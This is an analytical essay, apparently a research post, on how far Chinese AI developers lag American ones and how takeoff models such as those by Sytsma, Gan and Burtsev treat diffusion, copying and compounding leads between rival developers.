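Chinese developers had matched ten American record-holders since September 2024, including some not in the table, after an average of 6.5 months. That average is a little too low because it leaves out the three records still unmatched in August.

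Individual rows depend heavily on small differences in score. Kimi K2 Thinking came within one point of o3 after less than seven months. The tie rule in Epoch AI's US–China study would have counted that as a match, shortening the wait for a rival to match o3 by almost three months.

The choice of test matters at least as much. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on a mathematics contest within seven weeks of o1's full release, but on the ECI no Chinese model matched o1 for seven months. A developer can copy one ability quickly but take much longer to match the rest of the leading model's abilities.

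### Where a time gap misleads

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the measured lag grows by one day each day until a new release suddenly shortens it. Before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By Epoch AI's scores and its one-point tie rule, the lag fell from 7.1 months on 15 July to 4.4 months on 16 July, then rose to 5.3 months by mid-August. The sudden drop reflected the timing of a release rather than a day's research progress, so an average over a long period is more informative than any single day's figure.

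scaling01 deals with the steps by reporting a range. Kimi K3's score was between those of two American models, one released 4.4 months before it and the other 5.3. A smooth trend through each country's best models gave 6.1 months instead. Trend lines are less sensitive to the date of a single release, but they are slow to register a real change of pace.

A jump by the leader hardly affects this kind of lag at first. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI, a five-point gain over the previous record that equals more than four months of progress at the usual rate. The release immediately widened the gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models, but the lag in time stayed the same because the date on which American models had passed the best Chinese one didn't change.

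scaling01 therefore distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, but they differ if either side changes speed. Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was about five months. Measured from the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, however, the central forecasts for a Chinese model to match it were between nine and 11 months. Those forecasts depend on extending short trends, so they are much less certain than the backward-looking figure, but they answer the question that matters more in a takeoff.

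The gap in level between open and closed models has swung widely since October. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to cut the gap on the firm's index from 12 points to 3. Six weeks later, after the releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days but was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

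Estimates of the lag in months have also changed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* took its four-month figure from a Mozilla report in September. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Some of that change may be real, since Ahmed points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, but different measures and unlucky timing could explain much of it.

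Chinese models tend to look closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and attributed the small gap partly to the index's emphasis on agents and short programming tasks. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index in October, a month after Astra's release.

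Unreleased models are a further problem, because nobody outside a company can test them. If both the leader and the follower finish a model some time before releasing it, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the company didn't release Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, until 9 June. Measuring how far rivals lag from Fable 5's release date therefore misses three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add about another month to their lead. If leaders hold back their best models for longer during a takeoff, release dates will make followers seem to be catching up even though they may be falling behind.

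Developers can also train their models for well-known benchmarks, or report only the tests on which they do well. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, not eight. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, but only 42% to 78% on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

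PortBench may be a harder test that leaves more room for models to differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, trained for the public benchmark. But Epoch AI also notes evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. For this reason, and because unreleased models are missing from its data, it thinks its estimate may be too short.

The lag also varies by task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models in cyberattack skills,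 although the model beat them at designing web pages that same month.

### Copying, discovery or a later start

Even a perfectly measured lag wouldn't tell us how much followers learn from leaders. A rival can match an advance by copying it or by discovering it independently. Suppose it copies at the rate ε and discovers at the rate *d*, both constant. Then

average wait = 1 / (ε + d)

An average wait of six months means that ε and *d* add up to 2 per year, but it doesn't determine either of them. If the leader stopped every leak, the wait would lengthen to two years if ε is 1.5 and *d* is 0.5, but to only eight months if ε is 0.5 and *d* is 1.5. Both cases fit today's data equally well but imply very different takeoffs.

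A steady lag can occur even without diffusion. If one developer buys the same number of chips and does the same research as another but starts seven months later, it will stay seven months behind without learning anything from the leader. Public research and similar hardware would help both progress at the same rate.

A recent case from theoretical computer science shows that independent discovery can easily look like copying. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation produced by its AI. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

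Anthropic's model found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI released anything to copy. Copying came afterwards, when researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Because independent discovery and copying both happened so quickly, someone who knew only the publication dates might have concluded that one company had copied the other.

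The case is probably not typical. The hypothesis was famous, so several companies had reason to try their models on it, and a computer could check the answer. A new training method is harder to find independently because nobody tells rivals that there is something to look for. Still, companies that train similar models on the same scientific literature may increasingly make the same discoveries. Secrecy would then protect a leader less than the history of industrial leaks suggests.

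Estimating ε separately requires seeing how the lag changes when only copying gets harder. The distillation crackdown of autumn 2026 comes close to meeting that condition. American companies strengthened their defences, and for about two months Chinese developers released no model that attracted much attention. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation.

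But K3.1 Pro is, according to Franzen, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, so much of its ability could date from before the crackdown. Export controls were affecting Chinese developers at the same time, so a slowdown wouldn't show how much they had relied on distillation either.

scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. He suggests distillation as one explanation, and another is that followers can see which direction works. He also suggests that they trained for the kinds of tasks in the index, or that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies were lucky. Only the first two explanations involve diffusion, and the index can't tell them apart from the others.

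### Adoption lag and replication lag

Replication lags and the adoption lags that economists measure can move in opposite directions.

| | Adoption lag | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | People and firms that use the technology | A rival developer that builds its own version |
| What starts the clock | Invention, or sometimes commercial launch | Release of the leader's product, or its completion if known |
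| What stops the clock | First use in a given country | Release of a rival product that performs as well |
| Typical values | 41 to 45 years on average for historical technologies, about 6 for the internet, days for access to chatbots | About 4 to 9 months for leading AI models |
| What shortens it | Low prices, existing infrastructure, skilled users, open markets | Published methods, staff moves, distillation, more chips, the rival's own research |
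| Forecast question | When can a country start to benefit? | How long can the leader stay ahead? |

A forecaster who uses an adoption lag to predict competition can overestimate or underestimate how long rivals take to catch up. If the lag were Comin and Hobijn's 45 years, the first company to build a very powerful AI system could keep it to itself for decades. That is about 77 times as long as Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models. A forecaster who used WIPO's four-day lag for generative AI would instead expect rivals to be practically level at all times. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves only 0.15 points in four days, but the measured gap between open and closed models was 8 points.

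A replication lag is a poor predictor of when countries will benefit from AI. Even if Chinese developers need only seven months to match an American model, farms and hospitals around the world could take longer to start using AI of that level, since even ChatGPT's use grew over years. Countries that can't build a leading model may still use AI widely. Singapore has never built one and is among the heaviest users of AI.

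Policies can also affect one lag without affecting the other. Export controls on chips make it harder for a Chinese company to train a rival model, but they don't stop a Chinese office worker from using an existing one. If an American company refuses to sell its chatbot in a country, people there may adopt it later or never. But local developers get a protected market, which could help them pay for a replica.

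Some forecasts need both the replication lag and the adoption lag. AISI treats the open-weight lag as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to strengthen their defences before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That time is the replication lag of an open-weight developer plus the adoption lag of the attackers, who only have to download the model. The total was about four to seven months for the open models that AISI tested in 2026. AISI warns that this range doesn't predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

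Epoch AI's generous rule for catching up suits defensive planning better than it suits forecasts of which developer will lead. Defenders need to know how soon an open model might plausibly be as dangerous as a closed one, because waiting until it has probably caught up could be too late. Four months is therefore a safer planning assumption than seven.

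## How takeoff models and scenarios represent followers

Anyone who models a takeoff with more than one developer has to decide how quickly followers catch up with the leader. Growth economists have estimated many catch-up speeds, but none of the takeoff models and scenarios below uses one. Some forecasters fit the speed to their own judgement of the AI race, some try a wide range of values, and others leave followers out.

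### Two rival blocs

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single product with capital, human workers and AI that can replace people at any task. Sytsma follows the logarithmic gaps between the blocs rather than the blocs themselves:

- Δx is the gap in technology quality, or how much a unit of labour produces, whether human or AI.
- Δz is the gap in deployment, or how much AI labour each bloc puts to work.
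- Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres.
- Δy is the gap in income per person, which depends on technology, deployment and capital.

The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. Once that has faded, the gaps change according to

dΔx/dt = λ_x · Δx + β · Δz

dΔz/dt = λ_z · Δz + ρ · Δx

dΔh/dt = λ_h · Δh + μ · Δy

If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, an extra term pulls Δz back down, and Δh replaces Δz in the first equation.

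Diffusion enters the model through λ_x. If λ_x is −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years without other influences. If λ_x is positive, the gap widens because the leader uses its better AI to speed up its research. λ_x therefore represents the net effect of copying and self-improvement.

Sytsma let λ_x vary from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. He based the negative end on studies of how fast research results lose value. Economists usually assume 15% a year, and he allowed up to twice that in case AI spreads faster. But an invention loses value both when rivals copy it and when something better replaces it, and only the copying is diffusion. He cites Eaton and Kortum as well as Comin and Hobijn but doesn't use their numbers.

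The positive end comes from

λ_x ≈ θ · s · (m − 1) · 1.4

The 1.4 is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of software efficiency if efficiency doubles every six months. *m* is how many times faster software improves once AI does the research. Sytsma set it at 4, based on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. He assumed that half of this progress raises general technology quality (*s* = 0.5) and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.53, which he rounded down.

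θ is really a second diffusion parameter, and Sytsma chose its value for simplicity. If rivals copied 90% of the speed-up instead of 75%, the upper limit would be 0.21.

The formula also seems to mix two quantities. It gives how much the leader's logarithmic advantage grows each year, but in the model λ_x multiplies the existing advantage. The two agree only when the logarithmic gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. With λ_x at 0.5 and no other influences, a 2.7-fold advantage becomes 7.4-fold after 17 months and 55-fold after another 17. The leader soon accelerates far beyond the fourfold speed-up behind the estimate. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, runaway gaps would settle at a very large but finite size.

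Whether a lead compounds also depends on how quickly investment follows productivity and on whether hardware limits deployment, which gives four cases:

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | A lead compounds if λ_x + λ_z > 0 or βρ > λ_x · λ_z | A lead can compound if higher income pays for hardware fast enough, for example if βμ > λ_x · (λ_h + μ) |
| Slow investment | The conditions are the same, but the income gap opens more slowly | A lead can compound after a delay, as income pays for hardware, hardware allows deployment and deployment improves technology |

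In the top left case, better technology encourages deployment, and the leader learns from deployment how to improve its technology. Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year on their own. Then λ_x · λ_z is 0.04, and the lead compounds if β and ρ are each just above 0.2. Sytsma had no evidence for either parameter, so he sampled each uniformly from 0 to 1. With enough hardware, these ranges favour divergence even when diffusion is fairly fast.

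He ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. Averaged over the different head starts and investment speeds, 21% converged, 28% diverged slowly and 51% gave the leader at least 100 times the follower's income. In the slowly diverging runs, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. A longer head start made gaps of at least a hundredfold more common. They occurred in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

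These percentages mostly reflect the range for λ_x. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 runs should have had a positive value. Under Sytsma's stability conditions, none of those runs can converge, and 1,942 of them, or about 78%, reached the hundredfold gap. In the remaining 1,500 or so, where diffusion outweighed self-improvement, about 56% converged and fewer than 6% reached the hundredfold gap. The 51% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that one bloc will dominate. It would have been much lower if Sytsma had made less of the range positive.

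The success of a late response by the follower also depended on the sign of λ_x. Sytsma let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. A moderate package of limits on the leader's research, hardware and investment prevented 68% of hundredfold gaps when λ_x was negative but only 6% when it was positive. Trying to keep the leader's AI out of other markets prevented 15% of these gaps when λ_x was negative and less than 1% when it was positive.

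### A follower that copies and does research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates copying from the follower's own research. The question is how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at *F* and the follower at *F_B*, the follower advances by

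dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI. The second term is Nelson and Phelps's rule with δ in place of *c*, and it disappears if the follower takes the lead.

Gan sets δ at 10.6% of the gap per month. Gan chose this value and the strength of the follower's own research so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both targets are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Six months is close to the measured lag of Chinese models, but nobody has measured the 12 months because no leader has stopped.

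The two targets determine δ because copying slows down as the gap closes. A follower that relied entirely on its own research, at a steady speed, would cover a six-month lead in six months. If it needs 12, most of its earlier progress must have come from copying. For a follower with constant research speed *a* and an initial gap *G*,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

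The lead here is in months. A ratio of two gives a *u* of about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81%. This share depends heavily on the targets, since with the same 12-month catch-up, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

This is very fast diffusion by economists' standards. Gan's follower closes about the same share of the gap in a month as the industries that Griffith and colleagues studied closed in a year. Its rate is also more than four times the fastest in Sytsma's range, though the models measure capability on different scales.

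Such heavy copying leaves the follower with very little research of its own, about as much as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That is hard to believe of China, whose developers train large models and publish new methods. Gan also tried versions with less copying and more research, keeping the lag at six months:

| Copying's share of initial progress | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of a pause (months) | After 12 months | After 24 months |
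|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A six-month lag is compatible with every row, so a leader can't tell from the lag alone whether it could safely stop for six months or for 12.

Catch-up times fall during the pause because Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and so takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. In the main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, at which point the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. The agreement's duration depends on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

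Gan's test applies to Plan A, the recommendation in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes a verified pause from 2035. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would also force AI labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Plan A would therefore deliberately speed up diffusion, and the main danger would come from a project that kept its research secret while everyone else's was open.

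*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, suggests that this danger is manageable. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace.

Gan's equation makes a project with few chips look more dangerous, because it assumes that copying requires no compute. In the constant-speed version, cutting the follower's own research by 90% lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 28, but the follower still closes 82% of the gap in the first year. A real project with few chips would probably do much worse, since it couldn't train a model of the leader's size even if it knew how.

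### Developers that speed up each other's research

In both of these models, ideas flow from the leader to the follower. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), they flow in every direction. An improvement at one developer makes research at another more productive, and some of the benefit may later return to the first.

Burtsev defines a reproduction number for a single developer, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the boost that better AI gives to further research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

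For several developers, a table of numbers K_ij describes how strongly an improvement at developer *j* raises later progress at developer *i*. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8 at home and 0.3 for improvements that arrive from the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. (In general, it is the largest eigenvalue of the table.)

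Burtsev simulated three networks. The table shows how many years each took to reach what he labelled artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which he placed at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of the current approach to AI.

| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that exchange little | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
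| Open exchange between developers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competition between global blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The one-year delay applies only to the competing blocs. Burtsev chose it to represent slow transmission, copying and integration of advances between rivals. Each network has a single delay, so the year also includes the time a bloc's own improvements take to help its research and isn't a pure diffusion lag.

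The delay doesn't affect whether progress becomes self-amplifying, but it does limit the speed. However much research the blocs do, an advantage can't grow faster than

ln(reproduction number) / delay

The blocs start with a reproduction number of about 1.15, so with a one-year delay the limit is 14% a year. Halving the delay would double the limit.

All the transfer strengths and delays are illustrative, and Burtsev set the basic pace of progress to match surveys of experts rather than any diffusion data, so the years in the table shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The more interesting result is that open exchange produces the shortest path to superintelligence despite having the least research effort. Diffusion can therefore move the frontier as well as help followers catch up with it. Sytsma's and Gan's equations leave out diffusion's effect on the frontier.

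### Models without followers

Earlier takeoff models did not include rival AI projects. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a compute-centric framework that treated the world as one AI project with shared stocks of hardware and software. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, modeled the economy more fully but also treated the world as a whole. These models borrow a good deal from growth theory, including the idea that research gets harder over time. They need no estimate of diffusion between countries because they have only one economy.

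Davidson and several co-authors have since developed a more general theory of how technologies contribute to one another's progress. Cunningham and colleagues built on it to calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or compute if a gain of one ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising.

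Their condition describes a single research system and has no term for what rivals copy. It still matters for followers, because a developer that crossed the threshold first could accelerate while the others did not. The income in their model can also represent one company's revenue, which the company spends on more chips and data. A leader with more customers would then have a stronger feedback loop than its followers, much as in Sytsma's model.

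The AI Futures Project's own forecasting model also predicts the dates of milestones rather than the course of a race. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

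A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports that the model's median forecasts for the time between the earlier milestone and this one range from nine to 18 months, and its 90th-percentile forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A follower six months behind would miss much of a nine-month takeoff, but its lag would hardly matter in a 15-year takeoff.

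### Scenarios that assume a lead

Nick Bostrom made the same comparison between the lag and the length of the takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He took his lags from twentieth-century technology races between countries, such as those for nuclear weapons, satellites and long-range missiles. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If such gaps of months to years are typical, a takeoff that lasts days or weeks will probably be over before a second project begins its own. If takeoffs last many years, several projects will probably go through them at the same time. With takeoffs of intermediate length, there could be one project taking off or several at once.

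These are replication lags, so they suit the question better than the adoption lags of telephones or cars. But there were few such races, and the projects depended on large factories, test sites and government budgets. An AI developer can also learn from a rival's product by using it, which countries developing atomic bombs could not do.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, specifies followers' lags as part of its story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and about six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and by that autumn DeepCent is two months behind.

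The lags are the authors' judgements, so the scenario isn't evidence that diffusion would be that fast. But it does include theft, a form of diffusion that the explicit equations leave out. Gan's follower closes the gap gradually and Sytsma's diffusion term is also smooth, whereas a thief obtains everything in the stolen file at once. The thief would start to fall behind again if the leader's next model stayed secret.

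In other scenarios, the size of the lead depends on policy choices such as chip controls. Anthropic describes two possible outcomes for the United States and China in 2028, and argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. The think tank CFG arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. This is useful for exploring possibilities, but it assumes a level of concentration that a diffusion model ought to help explain.

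### Whether leads erode or compound

Sytsma says the underlying disagreement is between people who expect rivals to invest, imitate and catch up, as they have with most earlier technologies, and people who think AI could let a leader entrench itself permanently.

Tom Davidson made a case for lasting leads in a 2025 essay for Forethought, *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* He argued that one country could become dominant through economic growth alone. A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, because a bigger economy can do more research:

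dY/dt = 0.05 · Y²

The follower starts at size 1 and grows by 5% a year, while the leader starts at size 2 and grows by 10%.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

The follower is always exactly ten years behind the leader, but the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's keeps rising. At a constant growth rate, the fixed lag would have kept that ratio at two.

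The example leaves out diffusion, which people who expect leads to erode consider its main flaw. If both economies could immediately use all of each other's research, they would grow at the same rate and the ratio would never change. Recent history also supports their view. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported on a Stanford study that reached that conclusion, and Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with less computing power.

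The best reply to the argument from history is probably that recent leads were short because people did most of the research and the leading companies sold their models soon after finishing them. A leader whose AI did most of the research could keep its work to itself and still use whatever its rivals published.

The best counterargument is that acceleration may not last and that secrecy slows research. Research gets harder as a field runs out of easy discoveries, and the leader meets the harder problems first. In Burtsev's model, this growing difficulty eventually ends the self-amplifying phase unless someone finds a new approach. Closed laboratories in his model also took more than twice as long as the open network to get from AGI to superintelligence. A leader that stopped sharing would avoid part of that delay only if its rivals kept publishing, and they would have less reason to publish.

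A temporary acceleration could still be enough for a leader that used it to gain a military or economic advantage before it ended. In Sytsma's simulations, a lead could also compound when technology diffused, if income from AI paid for more hardware and wider use. This rarely produced an extreme gap, and it took longer than the average of about ten years that a self-improving leader needed to become 100 times as rich.

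Much of the dispute is about whether ideas would spread faster if research sped up. If research and copying both became ten times as fast, a six-month lag would fall to about 18 days, and the leader would be no further ahead in research progress than before.

AI could help followers reconstruct a method from a released model, but it would do much less to speed up data centre construction. The leaders' advantage therefore seems more likely to erode while they keep releasing their best models, and more likely to compound if they stop.

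The existing equations can't test the two views because they hold the speed of copying constant. Gan's δ stays at 10.6% a month however fast the leader's research becomes, and Sytsma's λ_x stays the same throughout each 20-year run. A modeller would have to let the speed of copying change with the speed of research, and would need evidence on how closely the two speeds move together.

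## What happens when the economic equations are given AI numbers

Suppose a follower does no research of its own and copies every algorithm the leader finds, with a mean lag of seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models. Suppose also that the leader's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that reaching a given capability takes it a third as much compute as the year before.

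The tripling comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. It covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the training that follows. This makes it a better fit for a lag measured on finished models, but the compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. The example therefore starts with tripling, and the first table repeats the example with tenfold growth.

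### Why the spread of lags matters

If *T* is the mean lag in years, the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's is

constant arrival rate: lead = 1 + gT

fixed lag: lead = e^(gT)

The first line is the reciprocal of Eaton and Kortum's steady state. In the second, every idea takes exactly seven months to reach the follower, so the follower is where the leader was seven months ago. With *g* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and *T* = 7/12, the leads are factors of 1.6 and 1.9, respectively.

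Real waits are probably somewhere in between. A rival might have to hear of an idea, then understand it, then get it to work. If rivals complete each stage at a constant rate, and each takes a third of the total time on average, the lead is (1 + gT/3)³. This three-stage model closely matches the leak times that Flemish firms reported. It predicts 12% of leaks in the first six months, 31% in the next six and 27% in the six after that, compared with 10%, 32% and 28% in the survey.

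| Leader's efficiency | gT | Constant arrival rate | Three stages | Fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Grows tenfold every year | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Triples, then *g* rises tenfold | 6.4 | 7.4 | 31 | 607 |
| Grows tenfold, then *g* rises tenfold | 13 | 14 | 164 | 680,000 |

The choice of lag distribution hardly matters at today's speed, but it changes the answer about 80-fold in the third row. At that speed the leader's efficiency triples every five weeks, and half of its stock of ideas is less than 23 days old. A follower with a fixed lag has none of those ideas. With a constant arrival rate, about a tenth of the leader's ideas reach the follower within 22 days, and these early arrivals make up much of what it has. So in a fast takeoff the quickest leaks matter more than the average one, but published lags are nearly always averages.

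The logistic equation, in which distance slows copying, puts the follower further behind. With *c* at 12/7, or 1.71 a year, the leader is 2.8 times ahead when its efficiency triples every year. If *g* then rises tenfold, the follower can't keep up, and the leader's advantage doubles about every four weeks. Even when efficiency grows tenfold a year, *g* is 2.30, which exceeds *c*, so the follower keeps falling further behind. Chinese developers have stayed a fairly steady distance behind, so either this equation doesn't describe them, their *c* is higher, or their own research makes up the difference.

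Epoch AI's seven-month gap measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, which is different from the mean lag. With a constant arrival rate, a mean lag of seven months would produce a gap of only 5.4 months, because early arrivals raise the follower's level. A seven-month gap requires a mean lag of 9.8 months. If *g* then rose tenfold and the mean lag stayed the same, the lead would grow from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of ten, while the gap would shrink from seven months to two and a half. A shrinking gap in months is therefore poor evidence that followers are learning faster.

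### Ideas that add up and ideas that compound

The low figures in the constant-rate column depend on how ideas combine. In Eaton and Kortum's model, each idea is a separate draw that adds to a stock, and the stock grows exponentially because researchers find more ideas every year. Algorithmic improvements seem closer to compounding, with each one multiplying the efficiency achieved by the others.

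Suppose the leader finds 12 ideas a year and each raises efficiency by 9.6%, so that efficiency also triples each year. With a mean lag of seven months, the follower is missing seven ideas on average, whatever the distribution of the lags. Its typical disadvantage is a factor of 1.096⁷, or 1.9. If the leader finds ten times as many ideas, the follower is missing 70 and the lead is a factor of 607. When ideas compound, random arrival no longer limits the lead, and the fixed-lag formula gives the typical lead for any distribution of lags.

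In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained tiny models on different combinations of public data and public designs from 2019 to 2025 to test how improvements in the two interact. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. This makes compounding a reasonable first assumption, at least between data and design. But the results may not capture the full value of new designs at larger scales, since Patel and Han think new designs contributed mainly by making much larger training runs possible.

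Some ideas are worth little without others. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of two processes that a developer needs together, where

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the leader makes both processes ten times as efficient, its overall efficiency rises tenfold. A follower that copies only one of the two improvements becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Obsolescence, however, helps the follower, which can skip any method that a later one replaces.

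A follower's compute also affects how much it benefits from an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The gap between a follower stuck at small scale and the frontier would therefore grow by two-thirds every year, even if the follower copied every idea immediately. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that the size of this effect depends on how a company measures algorithmic progress. He guesses that companies measure it every few months, in which case the effect distorts their figures only slightly.

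### Fifty years and seven months on one scale

In both formulas the lag appears only in the product *gT*, so the same lag can have a large or small effect, depending on how far the frontier moves in the meantime.

In the 1994 estimates, Japanese ideas take 50 years on average to reach the United States, and the stock of ideas grows by 5.7% a year. Multiplying the lag by the growth rate gives about 2.9, compared with 0.64 for the AI follower. The AI lag is therefore 86 times shorter in years but only about four and a half times shorter relative to the growth of the frontier. With a constant arrival rate, the AI follower has 61% of the leader's ideas, while the United States has 26% of Japan's. If AI research sped up four and a half times and copying didn't, the AI follower's share would also fall to about 26%.

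If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the product is 1.3 and half of the remaining difference disappears. All the doubts about the 50-year figure also apply to this comparison.

The comparison also depends on the unit. The 5.7% is growth in the stock of ideas, and in Eaton and Kortum's model productivity grows at only 1/θ of that rate. With θ at 1.6, productivity grows by 3.6% a year and the product for Japan and the United States falls to 1.8. Algorithmic efficiency is output per unit of input, so it is closer to productivity than to a count of ideas. It is therefore fairer to compare 1.8 with the AI figure of 0.64, a difference of less than a factor of three. Using the same θ to convert the AI figure into ideas gives 1.0, compared with 2.9 for Japan and the United States. The ratio is the same, but there is no particular reason why θ should be 1.6 for AI.

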